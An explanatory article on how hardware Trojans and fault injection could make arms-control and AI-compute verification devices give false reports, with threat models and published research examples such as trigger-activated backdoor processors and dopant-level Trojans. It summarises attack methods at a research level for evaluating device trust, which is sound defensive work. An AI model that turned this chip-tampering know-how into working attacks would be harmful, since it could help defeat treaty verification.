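# Hardware Trojans and fault injection: deciding whether a verification device can be trusted

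## What a verification device does and how it can be made to lie

A verification device is hardware whose measurements or reports one party uses to decide whether another party is keeping a rule. In nuclear arms control, inspectors have used neutron detectors to confirm that certain delivery systems (the missiles and aircraft that can carry warheads) held no nuclear material. Researchers now propose devices that would check how companies and states use AI chips. In both fields, the inspected party usually has the device on its own premises for long periods and may want it to give a false report.

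Engineers know two broad ways to attack a chip itself rather than its software. The first is a hardware Trojan, a concealed change built into the chip before it is used. The second is fault injection, which means disturbing a sound chip while it is running so that it makes an error at a moment useful to the attacker. Fault injection is called glitching when the disturbance is very short.

### A sealed box on a data cable

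A verification device might be a sealed metal box on the cable that connects an AI data centre to the outside world. The operator has promised a foreign government that it will run no undeclared work there. The box reads all the traffic and computes a hash for each batch, a short number that comes out completely different if even one bit of the data changes. It adds the time, signs the result with a secret key and sends it to the government's inspectors, who never see the traffic itself. Months later, the inspectors can pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce data that give exactly those hashes. A secured facility then checks whether the data fit the work the operator declared.

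*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists network taps of this general kind as one of six possible layers of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a gateway that hashes all of a data centre's traffic, but nobody has built it yet.

Hashes are useful because spot-checking them takes little work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. But this assumes that the box computed each hash from the traffic actually on the cable. If the box hashed something else, and the operator kept a matching set of harmless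 data, every check will pass, no matter how many are made.

The report is therefore useful to the inspectors only if they believe four things. All the traffic has to go through the box, with no second cable or hidden radio link. The box has to hash that traffic and nothing else. The signature has to come from this box and not from a laptop with a copy of its key. The box on the cable today has to be the same, inside and out, as the one they examined before it was installed. Guards and cameras can deal with the second cable, but the other conditions are mostly claims about chips, which nobody can check just by looking at them.

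### Two parties who must trust the same box

The party under inspection is the host, and the party that relies on the report is the inspector. (Papers with a background in cryptography tend to use "prover" and "verifier".) The inspector worries about a false pass, where the host breaks the rule but the device reports no violation. The host is about to let the inspector's equipment read all the model weights and custom­ers' data in its data centre, and worries that this information could leak to a rival.

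The hashes themselves reveal almost nothing, but a tampered-with processor could leak stolen data by sending each hash slightly early or late, encoding the data in the delays. To counter this, Cankaya and colleagues place a component controlled by the host on the outgoing line to even out the timing.

In arms control, the two kinds of assurance are called authentication and certification. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the system works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In ordinary computing, the word means checking a user's identity.) Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe to have around weapons or other sensitive sites, and that it neither stores nor transmits secrets.

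Certification by the host and authentication by the inspector conflict. To certify a device properly, the host wants to open it and study it, preferably alone, which also gives it the best opportunity to alter the device. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads, an inspector who supplied equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly take apart the equipment to be used, in an examination of up to eight hours with the inspector present, and it stored the equipment in its own facility between uses. The inspector's checks were limited by comparison. Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication under the treaty as mostly functional testing, in which a known radioactive source was held to the detector to see whether the count went up. Hardly anyone tested the counter's software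 for tampering.

A functional test will catch a broken detector, but it is much weaker against one rigged to give false readings only at chosen times. In one attack that Vavrek and colleagues consider, the host knows when the inspection will happen and plants software that duplicates a random 10% of the radiation events only during the inspection. The host then presents a weapon with 10% of its fissile material missing. A check with a calibration source at any other time would find nothing wrong.

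For warheads, engineers have tried to satisfy both sides with an information barrier, a system that processes the secret measurement internally and shows only pass or fail. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that this moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed about thirty years of such systems. They found none that a host would allow near classified items and that also gave the inspector high confidence in the result, which they attributed to a lack of trust in the electronics.

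The gateway design of Cankaya and colleagues is meant to avoid the dilemma by having no processor that both sides must trust. Each party supplies some of the parts and watches the other's through passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that copy a light signal. If the design works as drawn, it removes much of the burden. Most proposals still need at least one chip that both parties trust, so its origin matters.

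### The life of a chip

Most companies that design chips own no factory, and many also outsource part of the design work. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) follows a design from text file to finished product and treats every contact with an outside party, tool or component as a possible point of attack. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, includes the stage at which someone loads secret keys into the chip, which matters a great deal for a device that signs reports. The table follows a chip from its first line of code to its first repair.

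| Stage | What exists at this point | What someone could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | Text in a special programming language, some of it bought in as ready-made blocks | An employee, a supplier or a doctored design tool adds logic that the specification never asked for |
| Netlist | A list of logic gates and their connections, which software generates from the code | The software, or a person editing its output, slips in extra gates |
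| Layout | The geometric plan of every layer of the chip | An outside design house adds, removes or reroutes gates |
| Masks | The stencils for printing each layer | One altered stencil puts the same change into every chip it prints |
| Fabrication | Finished circuits on silicon | The factory alters the doping of a few transistors (the impurities that determine how they conduct) and leaves the wiring as drawn |
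| Packaging | The chip in a protective case with metal contacts | The packager adds an antenna or a second piece of silicon inside the case |
| Testing and key loading | A working chip that receives its secret keys | A tester waves altered chips through, or someone copies the keys |
| Board assembly | The chip on a circuit board among other parts | The assembler fits an extra chip, or a substitute |
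| Shipping | The complete device | Someone swaps it for a lookalike |
| Installation | The device at the host's site | The host leads traffic around it, or attaches equipment to its power supply |
| Repair | An opened device | A spare part or an update brings in a change long after the first inspection |

The table is a simplification. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of 18 categories of threats to custom chips, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The categories cover threats that arise as early as the design requirements, as well as threats to the IT systems used for the work.

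Sources disagree about how late in this sequence a Trojan can arrive. Rekhi and colleagues say nobody can insert one after packaging, and they leave key loading, use and disposal out of their analysis of Trojans. Sisejkovic and colleagues also count an antenna in the package, or an infected device that a distributor swaps for a genuine one. The disagreement is largely about definition, since the NIST paper considers only circuits inside the silicon, and no one can redraw those once the factory has made them. An inspector has reason to prefer the wider definition, because a swapped chip gives the same false report as an altered one.

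A check cannot detect tampering that happens at a later stage. A proof that the design code is clean does not rule out altered masks, and a chip that passes inspection at the factory can still be tampered with in transit. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the countermeasures from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

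### Keys, secure boot and attestation

Even if the chip in the box is exactly what its designers intended, a remote inspector receives only messages and needs a way to tell that a message came from this chip, running the right software.

The chip holds a secret number, its signing key, and the inspector holds a matching public number. The chip uses the secret key to compute a signature for each report, and anyone with the public number can check that the signature matches the report. If someone changes the report afterwards, it no longer matches. But the check shows only that the signer had the key. If the host copies the key out of the chip, it can sign any report on any computer, and the signature will still pass the inspector's check.

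Ensuring that the device runs the right software is harder, because software is easy to replace. Designers therefore make one small part of the chip, called the root of trust, as hard to alter as they can. It starts before everything else, holds the secret keys and is the basis for trusting whatever the chip loads later. In a process called secure boot, the root of trust checks the first piece of software in memory when the power comes on, and runs it only if it carries a valid signature from the approved author. That piece then checks the next one in the same way, and so on until the whole system is running.

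Secure boot keeps the wrong software from running, but it doesn't show anyone outside the device what is running, so an inspector uses attestation to find out. The inspector sends the device a fresh random number. The device replies with a signed statement containing that number, the device's identity and the hashes of the software it has loaded. The inspector then compares the hashes with those of the approved version. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot replay an old answer.

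Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common in AI chips for ordinary cybersecurity reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, already has a protected area for sensitive computation that could be used to attest where the chip is. It is unclear whether such features would withstand a host with the resources of a state, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of relying on them.

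Attestation also has a built-in limit, because it relies on hardware to report on the software. If the root of trust contains a hidden circuit, or skips a check at the wrong moment, the inspector will still receive a correctly signed message with all the right hashes.

### A change that waits and an error on demand

A Trojan consists of a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. In the box on the data cable, the trigger might be a particular pattern in the traffic, and the payload might be a switch from hashing the real traffic to hashing harmless data that the host has prepared. Until the pattern arrives, the box works to specification, so it will pass any test that does not contain the pattern. Someone has to insert the Trojan in advance, perhaps by years, at one of the companies that handle the design or the chip. After that, the host may never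 need to touch the device. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed Trojan outside the laboratory as of 2023, though they add that a company that found one might prefer not to announce it.

An attacker can inject a fault by pushing a chip outside the limits of voltage, temperature or clock speed within which it computes reliably. Even a tiny fraction of a second outside them may make the chip misread a value or skip an instruction. Most such errors would only crash the device, which doesn't help the host. But if the error occurs just as secure boot compares a signature, the chip may accept software that the inspector never approved, and the device will then sign whatever that software produces. Faults can also expose secrets. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, reports that attackers have used fault injection and probing to extract activation keys, the secret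 values that some chips need to function. A signing key serves a different purpose, but it must also be stored inside the chip, so it may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

When the disturbance is over, the voltage returns to normal and the circuit is unchanged. A laboratory could take the chip apart layer by layer, compare every transistor with the layout and find no difference. So even a flawless search for hidden changes does not protect the inspector against injected faults. Sensors that detect a sudden drop in voltage, or software that makes every important check twice, can make a glitch much harder to carry out, but they do not stop a Trojan, which works at normal voltage and needs no error.

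The two attacks also require different kinds of access. Inserting a Trojan requires access to the supply chain, and a change to the masks affects every chip made from them. Glitching requires physical access to a running device, which the host very often has, but the host must attack each device separately unless several share a key. Some hosts could do both. A state with influence over a chip factory could add a small Trojan that switches off the voltage sensor meant to detect glitches. An evaluator who tested the sensor's design but never examined the finished chip would miss the Trojan.

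## Setting out who could attack, at which stage and at what cost

An evaluator cannot test a device against every possible attack, so the work starts with a threat model. The threat model sets out in writing who might attack the device, what they would gain, which stages of its life they can reach and what the attack would cost them. A bank and a treaty inspectorate could buy the same chip and need very different tests. The bank mostly fears thieves who get hold of a finished card, while the inspectorate may have to fear the company that designed the chip.

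### Going through the stages

For a verification device, the evaluator can build the threat model in five steps:

1. Write down the false results that someone would want. In the case of the box on the data cable, the host wants harmless hashes to pass. The inspector's government might want the box to leak model weights, and either side might want to make the other look like a cheat.
2. For each stage from design code to repair, name the organisation in control, anyone else with access, and the government that could give them orders.
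3. Note what each of them could change without outsiders noticing, and what trace the change would leave.
4. Estimate the cost in money, time and accomplices, and whether the attacker pays it once or again for every device.
5. Put everyone who might obey the same government into one group, then go through the stages again as if each group were a single attacker.

Accomplices can matter more than money to an attacker who wants to change the masks of an existing chip. A specialist with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about any such change. Software enforces the approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and there are tests for anomalies, so a lone saboteur would struggle to get past these checks. If the government orders the change, the same people know about it but have good reason to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues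 therefore expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to protect the hardware too.

The evaluator will often not know who controls a stage, and should then assume the worst. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to AI treaties in general. For example, it assumes that developers will be able to split the training of a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would need devices at small sites as well as large ones, which would give a host more devices to tamper with.

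### One government behind every stage

In commercial security, there is usually somebody to trust. A company that doubts its chip factory can compare the finished chips with its own design, and a cloud customer who doubts the cloud provider can rely on the chip designer's attestation. In the treaty setting that Baker and colleagues consider, the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all work together against the inspector because their government has told them to. Several security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said this differed from the threats they normally plan for.

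An untrusted designer causes the most trouble. If the Trojan is in the design itself, the chip will match its layout, so the inspector has to examine the design for hidden functions as well. Designers also usually hold the key that signs updates, and secure boot will accept anything signed with it unless someone can revoke that key. Attestation has a similar weakness, because the inspector compares the device's hashes with reference values that normally come from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host and inspector could produce the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up on a system they both trust.

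How far the collusion extends depends on the host. A state that is home to a leading chip designer may control nearly every stage, whereas one that imports its chips may control only what happens after delivery. If the inspector's government has influence over the designer instead, the host has more reason to worry about Trojans than the inspector does. A treaty also gives inspectors some unusual powers, such as visiting the site and seeing designs that companies would otherwise keep secret.

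### Devices the host owns and devices the inspector supplies

Baker and colleagues think strong hardware precautions are most necessary when the host operates the device and the inspector does not trust its suppliers. A security feature inside the host's own AI chips would usually meet both conditions.

An inspector that supplies the device can guard against Trojans more easily. It can buy from companies it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. The comparison exposes a Trojan unless the suppliers have coordinated theirs. But using a trusted supplier does not prevent the host from glitching the device once the host has it. The host also has to protect itself against both leaks and sabotage by the device.

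Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on this problem. In the late 1970s, while governments were negotiating further limits on underground nuclear tests, Sandia took less than 18 months to build an unattended seismic station to monitor such tests, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). To pick up a small explosion, or one muffled by an underground cavity, the stations in a network have to be 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, they have to be well inside the border, where the host can reach them but the inspector mostly can't.

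Ross Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan to protect the seismometers by putting them in a steel tube in a borehole filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig them out would shake the ground, and the seismometers would detect it.

The data were harder to protect. The inspector needed proof that the readings were genuine, and the host wanted to read every message in case the station was sending home more than seismic data. An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that can read the messages can also forge them. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, describes two ways round this. The inspector could hand over the key after each message, but the host would then have to let the message out before reading it. With a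 two-key system, the station encrypts with a secret key and the host has only the matching decryption key, so it can read each message before passing it on but cannot forge one. In his example, every genuine message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. A forger who sends a random string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of it decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

Anderson describes two further precautions. A party that disliked a signed reading could claim that an official had defected with the key and forged the reading, so the station had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Each side would also suspect hidden functions in equipment built by the other, so one would produce several devices and the other would dismantle a sample. If the builder delivers ten and the other side installs one at random and dismantles the rest, a single rigged device has a one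 in ten chance of being installed. If all ten are rigged, dismantling any one should expose the fraud, provided the people doing it can recognise the change.

Simmons eventually considered the data problem solved. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he combined two or more authentication channels so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a record without detection unless all the parties conspire, and none of the data has to be kept secret from any of them. But Simmons assumed that the system collecting the data works. His solution protects against forgery, alteration and replay of the data, and it would not stop a Trojan between the seismometer and the signing circuit.

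### A missile count with room for a hidden message

The host was right to worry about hidden messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's version, trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would send a single signed bit, missile or no missile, to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Ten extra bits would be enough to reveal a silo's location, since they can distinguish 1,024 places.

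Klaus Schmeh retells Simmons's account on ScienceBlogs (2018). The experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia, which was supposed to help only with the hardware. Simmons realised that the cryptographic module, which the Soviets would build, could hide information about the location in its answers. The US National Security Agency agreed that this worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

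Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel. His simplest example uses two secret encryption keys, though the host believes there is only one. The keys encrypt the same message to different ciphertexts, but the host's decryption key recovers the correct message from either, so the host reads every message and finds nothing wrong. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the message with each and sees which result matches the ciphertext that was sent.

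Some modern signature schemes leave much more room for hidden messages because they mix a fresh random number into each signature, which gives a single message a huge number of valid signatures. A rigged device can keep drawing random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the hidden message, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Simmons wrote in 1998 that the earliest channels carried only a couple of bits, while popular signature schemes could by then hide a couple of hundred. Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme with no random number. If each message has only one valid signature, the device can't hide information in its choice of signature. It could still hide information in the timing of its messages, which the host has to control separately.

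Neither country ever used the scheme, which Simmons attributes to its cost. One of Schmeh's readers doubted that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, limited Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX missile. The hidden channel works the same way with either missile. A threat model that listed only the host as an attacker would not have covered this channel, because the party with something to gain was the equipment supplier.

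### Three tiers of attacker, and whether attacks scale

Samar Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*:

- **Companies** that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties mostly look for weaknesses in software. They might alter poorly protected firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or disguise one kind of computation as another. Secure boot and signed firmware can, in principle, deal with this.
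- **Well-funded groups outside government** can also attack selected devices physically. They can buy equipment that deduces keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, or that injects a voltage glitch while the chip is checking a licence.
- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuit with a focused beam of ions. They may also be able to plant a Trojan in the supply chain.

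The boundaries between the tiers are not firm. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. An evaluator should therefore use the tiers to estimate what an attacker can pay for, and not assume that an attacker with little money will find only minor flaws.

Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one, and that the more serious danger is a Trojan that spreads through a whole production run. Ansari gives no cost figures, but let *c* be the cost of altering one finished chip, *n* the number the host has to alter, and *F* the cost of getting a change into the design or the masks. Editing costs *n* × *c*, so the supply chain is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/*c*. If a treaty relies on a counter in every AI chip, and the host wants to use thousands of those chips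 for undeclared work, *n* is large and Ansari is probably right.

For many verification devices, however, *n* is one. A single altered chip may be enough in any of these cases:

- One device monitors everything, like the box on the data centre's only outside cable.
- One chip directs others. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which a malicious central processor gives honest AI chips instructions that nobody logs. Their remedy is for honest chips to demand a certificate from the other chips in the cluster.
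- Several devices share a key, so that a copy from one of them works for all.
- The host opens one chip to study it and finds a flaw in the design that it can then exploit cheaply in every other copy. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware.

Putting a Trojan in the whole production run also has a drawback for the attacker, because every chip then contains the evidence. Suppose an inspector takes apart 20 of 1,000 devices, chosen at random. If the host altered just one device, the inspector has a 2% chance of picking it. If the factory altered them all, every device the inspector opens contains the Trojan, and detection depends only on whether the laboratory can find it. The host may therefore prefer the slow and expensive edit when it needs only one altered device, because an inspector who checks a small random sample will probably miss it.

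Ansari concludes that devices need not be tamper-proof. Against companies and private groups, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. Against states, the aim should be to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later, the approach taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. This approach suits attacks on a finished device, where a broken seal or missing serial number would expose the host. It helps less against a Trojan inserted at the factory, because the device's seals would be intact. Inspectors would then have to rely on methods such as cutting chips open for analysis, which Ansari also mentions.

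### Three devices compared

Suppose a state has promised to stay below a limit on AI computation and controls the company that designs its AI chips. An inspector could use a power meter, a network tap or a counter inside each chip that records how many operations the chip performs. The table shows one plausible arrangement for each.

| | Power meter | Network tap | On-chip operation counter |
|---|---|---|---|
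| Who designs it | A meter company in a third country | Host and inspector together | The AI chip's designer, under the host's control |
| Who makes it | The same company | A factory the inspector trusts, with the host watching | A chip factory working to the designer's files |
| Who holds it | The host | The host | The host, inside every AI chip |
| Who repairs it | The host's electricians | The inspector's staff, with an escort | Nobody, though the designer can update the firmware |
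| What the host could do | Lead power around the meter, or swap or recalibrate it during a repair | Send traffic by another route, glitch the tap or replace it | Change the count through firmware, or have a Trojan put in the design |
| What the inspector could do | Learn about the site's work from its power use | Hide a channel in the tap's reports, or copy secret data | Little, without influence over the designer |
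| How many the host must defeat | One or a few per site | Each tap on a route it wants to hide | Every chip doing undeclared work, or one flaw they all share |

A Trojan in the power meter would hardly be worth the effort, because an attacker could bypass the meter with a second cable. The evaluator should focus on the wiring and on who is allowed to do repairs. Power use is also a crude measure. Ansari notes that it alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation, and that nobody has published its false alarm rate.

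Even an accurate meter can support a false report, because the inspector relies on the designer's figure for energy per operation to convert measured energy into a number of operations. If the designer overstates that figure by 20%, the host can leave a sixth of its operations undeclared and the declared number will still match the measured energy. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones as an approximate check.

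The tap has the most trustworthy origin of the three, so its main dangers begin at installation. But a tap on the outside cable captures little of the traffic between the AI chips. Baker and colleagues say that to capture all of it, manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips or in the same package. Moving the tap closer to the chips makes the inspector more reliant on the chip designer again.

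The counter could give the most direct measurement, and Nvidia's H100 already has a basic version that counts floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic of AI training). But Ansari points out that engineers built these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. A host that controls the firmware would not need a Trojan or a glitch to tamper with the count.

The energy meter is not a reliable check on the operation counter if the same designer supplies both the counter and the figure for energy per operation. A designer who overstates the energy per operation by 20% can also make the counter leave out one operation in six. The count inferred from the meter will then match the counter exactly, and both will be one-sixth too low.

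## Knowing what a hardware Trojan can look like

A chip designer who secretly makes an operation counter skip one operation in six has built the simplest kind of hardware Trojan. The error is always present, so anyone who runs a known number of operations and reads the counter will find it. Researchers have built Trojans that are much harder to find, mostly because they do nothing until a trigger activates them. To judge whether a test could expose a Trojan, an evaluator has to know what would activate it, what it would then do, and at which stage someone could have inserted it.

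### Triggers, payloads and points of insertion

The table sorts Trojans by trigger, with an example of each in a box that hashes a data centre's traffic.

| Trigger | What activates the Trojan | Example in the box on the data cable | Why a test may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always on) | Nothing, since the change acts from the first power-up | Every signing key comes from a small set that the host knows | The output looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the set |
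| Rare input | A pattern or sequence that the attacker chose in advance | A string of bytes in the traffic | The tester would have to guess the pattern |
| Counter | A certain number of events or clock ticks | Two years of operation | The test ends before the counter is full |
| Analogue | A physical quantity inside the chip, such as stored charge, passing a threshold | Traffic that makes one wire switch unusually often | Ordinary design simulations treat every signal as a 0 or a 1 and leave such quantities out |
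| External signal | Something that reaches the chip outside its normal data | A slight drop in the supply voltage | The laboratory tests the chip at its normal voltage |

A small counter can outlast any practical test. A 56-bit counter that increments on every tick of a 1 GHz clock takes about 2.3 years to fill, provided nobody resets it by switching off the device.

The most direct payload makes the device report a false result, such as a hash of harmless data in place of the real traffic. A Trojan could also leak the signing key, so that the host can forge reports, or weaken the random numbers from which the device makes its keys, so that the host can guess the keys. It could also shut the device down. The inspector will notice, but if the agreement allows occasional breakdowns, each shutdown gives the host some hours without monitoring.

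What a Trojan looks like depends largely on when it is inserted. Someone who can edit the design code adds a few lines, which the design software turns into gates and places on the chip. Someone at the factory has only the layout, with no names on the wires, and has to fit the change around existing circuits.

### Guessing a 64-bit trigger

Suppose a Trojan waits for one particular pattern of 64 bits. There are 2^64 possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tries a billion per second needs about 585 years to go through them all. If the tester picks patterns at random, some will repeat, and the chance of hitting the right one in that time is only 63%. The chance of hitting it in a day of testing is about 1 in 210,000.

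Adding testers doesn't solve the problem, because every extra bit in the trigger pattern doubles the work. A thousand testers working in parallel could try every 64-bit pattern in seven months, but the attacker can cancel out that gain by adding ten bits. A single tester could try every 32-bit pattern in only 4.3 seconds.

Attackers also have their own reason to choose a long trigger, since a Trojan that goes off by accident may expose them. If a device reads a billion random patterns per second, a 64-bit trigger has a 1.7% chance of turning up by accident within ten years. That may be an acceptable risk with one device, but 1,000 devices would have about 17 accidents between them. With 16 more bits, accidents would be 65,536 times rarer. (Real traffic isn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

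All of this applies to a tester who feeds data into a closed device and watches what comes out. Someone who reads the design code doesn't have to guess the pattern, because the code must contain the circuit that recognises it.

### The Illinois Malicious Processor

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) describes how King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois put triggers of this sort into a working computer. They modified the Leon3, a processor whose design code is public, and ran it with Linux on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user can configure after manufacture.

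Earlier Trojans had one fixed purpose. For example, King and colleagues mention an IBM design of 406 gates that could only steal one type of encryption key. King and colleagues instead built a general-purpose backdoor, so that the attacker could decide later how to use it.

One version of their processor checks the data passing through it for a preset sequence of bytes. When it finds the sequence, it stops blocking ordinary programs from the operating system's memory. An attacker who can run even a restricted program on the machine can then take full control. This version added 959 gates to the original 1,787,958 and 68 lines of design code to the original 11,195.

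In a second version, the attacker doesn't need a program on the machine and instead sends it an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet before rejecting it, and as it does, the processor detects the trigger and loads the packet's contents as hidden software. This software stays in a reserved part of the processor's fast memory, invisible to the operating system. In the demonstration, it made the login program accept a password of the attacker's choice for any account, and then removed itself. The attack required 1,341 extra gates, an increase of 0.08%, and 117 lines of code.

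The hidden software slows the computer down because it occupies memory that other programs would use. During a brief attack, benchmark programs ran only 1.34% slower than normal, compared with 1.32% when the researchers logged in with the real password and stole the same file. When they left the hidden software active throughout, the slowdown rose to 13%, which a careful tester could notice.

A network tap is particularly exposed to the second version because its purpose is to read what the host sends. The inspector could stop the first version by not letting the host run programs on the tap, but nobody can filter out a trigger without knowing what it is. The extra gates would also be harder to find in a larger chip. In a processor with a billion gates, 1,341 extra gates would be about one in 750,000.

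### A random number generator with all its wiring in place

Unlike a Trojan in the design code, one added at the factory makes the chip differ from its layout, but the difference may be in something nobody compares. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) looked for a change of this kind that needs no extra gates or wires, extending work they first presented in 2013.

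The impurities that make silicon conduct, called dopants, come in two types. A factory can permanently set a gate's output to 0 or 1 by putting the wrong type in a few chosen places, and the metal wiring above the gate will still look exactly as it should.

Becker and colleagues applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. (They did not alter an actual Intel chip.) The last stage of the generator holds two secret values of 128 bits each, a key *K* and a second value *c*. It produces each random number *r* by encrypting *c* with *K*, using the standard cipher AES:

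*r* = AES_*K*(*c*)

Normally, an outsider has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing *r*. In the Trojan version, all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* are constants that the attacker knows, which leaves only 2^*n* possible values of *r*. With *n* = 32, there are about 4.3 billion candidates, and a computer that tries a billion per second can test them all in just over four seconds. To anyone else the numbers still look random, because AES produces very different outputs from inputs that differ in only a few bits. With *n* = 32, the output passed every test in NIST's suite for random numbers.

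The change is small, but it affects about 900 transistors. Fixing *K* and 96 bits of *c* means altering 224 storage cells, and four of the 32 transistors in each cell need different doping.

Intel's design also includes a self-test that runs at every power-up. It feeds known data through the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Because only 32 bits have to match, an attacker can use simulation to search for constants that give the right checksum. Becker and colleagues estimate that the search takes about two billion tries on average. The Trojan then passes the self-test, which arouses no suspicion because it still catches ordinary manufacturing defects. A 128-bit checksum would have made the search infeasible, although the attacker could still try to tamper with the self-test itself.

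A Trojan like this would defeat one of the precautions planned for the seismic stations, which was to have each station generate its own signing key after both sides had sealed the station. The attacker could work out the key without having had a copy.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that a laboratory can detect this kind of change by taking the chip apart, although Becker and colleagues had expected that it would very probably miss it. They removed a chip's layers down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the silicon, and used a scanning electron microscope to distinguish all four combinations of dopant type and surrounding silicon. Their chip used the same principle as Becker's Trojan, but to protect a design against imitators. Imaging the contact layer may take up to 16 times as many images as imaging a metal layer. A laboratory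 can therefore see a dopant Trojan if it looks at the right layer and can pay for the images.

Dopant changes also limit the attacker, because they can only alter existing circuits. This makes it difficult to build an elaborate trigger, and a Trojan without a trigger is always on, so routine testing may find it. A random number generator is an unusually good target because nobody knows what its output should be, whereas the same change in a hashing circuit would produce wrong hashes from the start.

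### A single gate that stores charge

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed that a factory can add a well-hidden trigger too. Its Trojan fires when a particular wire switches many times in quick succession. Counting these switches with a digital circuit took 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. Yang and colleagues replaced that circuit with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors. The replacement takes up about as much room as one large cell, and they fitted it into the empty space that every layout contains.

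The capacitor takes a little charge from the wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. The charge leaks away if the wire switches rarely, but builds up if it switches often enough. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the Trojan overwrites one stored bit. In the demonstration, this bit determined whether the running program had full control of the processor. The researchers chose a wire that ordinary programs hardly ever switch but that an attacker's program can switch at will. The charge is gone a few microseconds after the switching stops, and the trigger can then be used again.

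No standard simulator could handle the digital and analogue parts together, so they had to have the processor manufactured to find out whether the Trojan worked. It worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. By their simulation, the trigger circuit draws at most half a microwatt, while the processor draws 16 to 24 milliwatts running those programs. The variation between programs is therefore thousands of times larger than the power the Trojan adds.

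Ten chips and five programs are a small sample, and the researchers had two advantages that a real attacker might lack. First, they had the design code, so they knew which wire to tap. A factory would have to work this out from the layout, which the researchers think is feasible with standard design tools. Second, they could run their own program on the chip. The host usually can't do this on a verification device that accepts only signed software, so it would have to activate the Trojan through the data that the device processes. Yang and colleagues didn't try this, but they expect it to be possible, for example in a radar whose chip reacts to a certain type of aircraft.

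They also point out that an attacker could tune the capacitor so that the Trojan fires only in the cold. This would be a convenient trigger for a device on the host's premises, because the host controls the room temperature.

### Trojans that prepare a later glitch

Ghandali's dissertation, *Stealthy parametric hardware Trojans in VLSI Circuits* (2019), describes a random number generator that works correctly under normal conditions but becomes predictable at one specific high temperature. The host also controls the device's power supply, which other Trojans exploit. These may do no harm on their own, but they make the chip easier to glitch.

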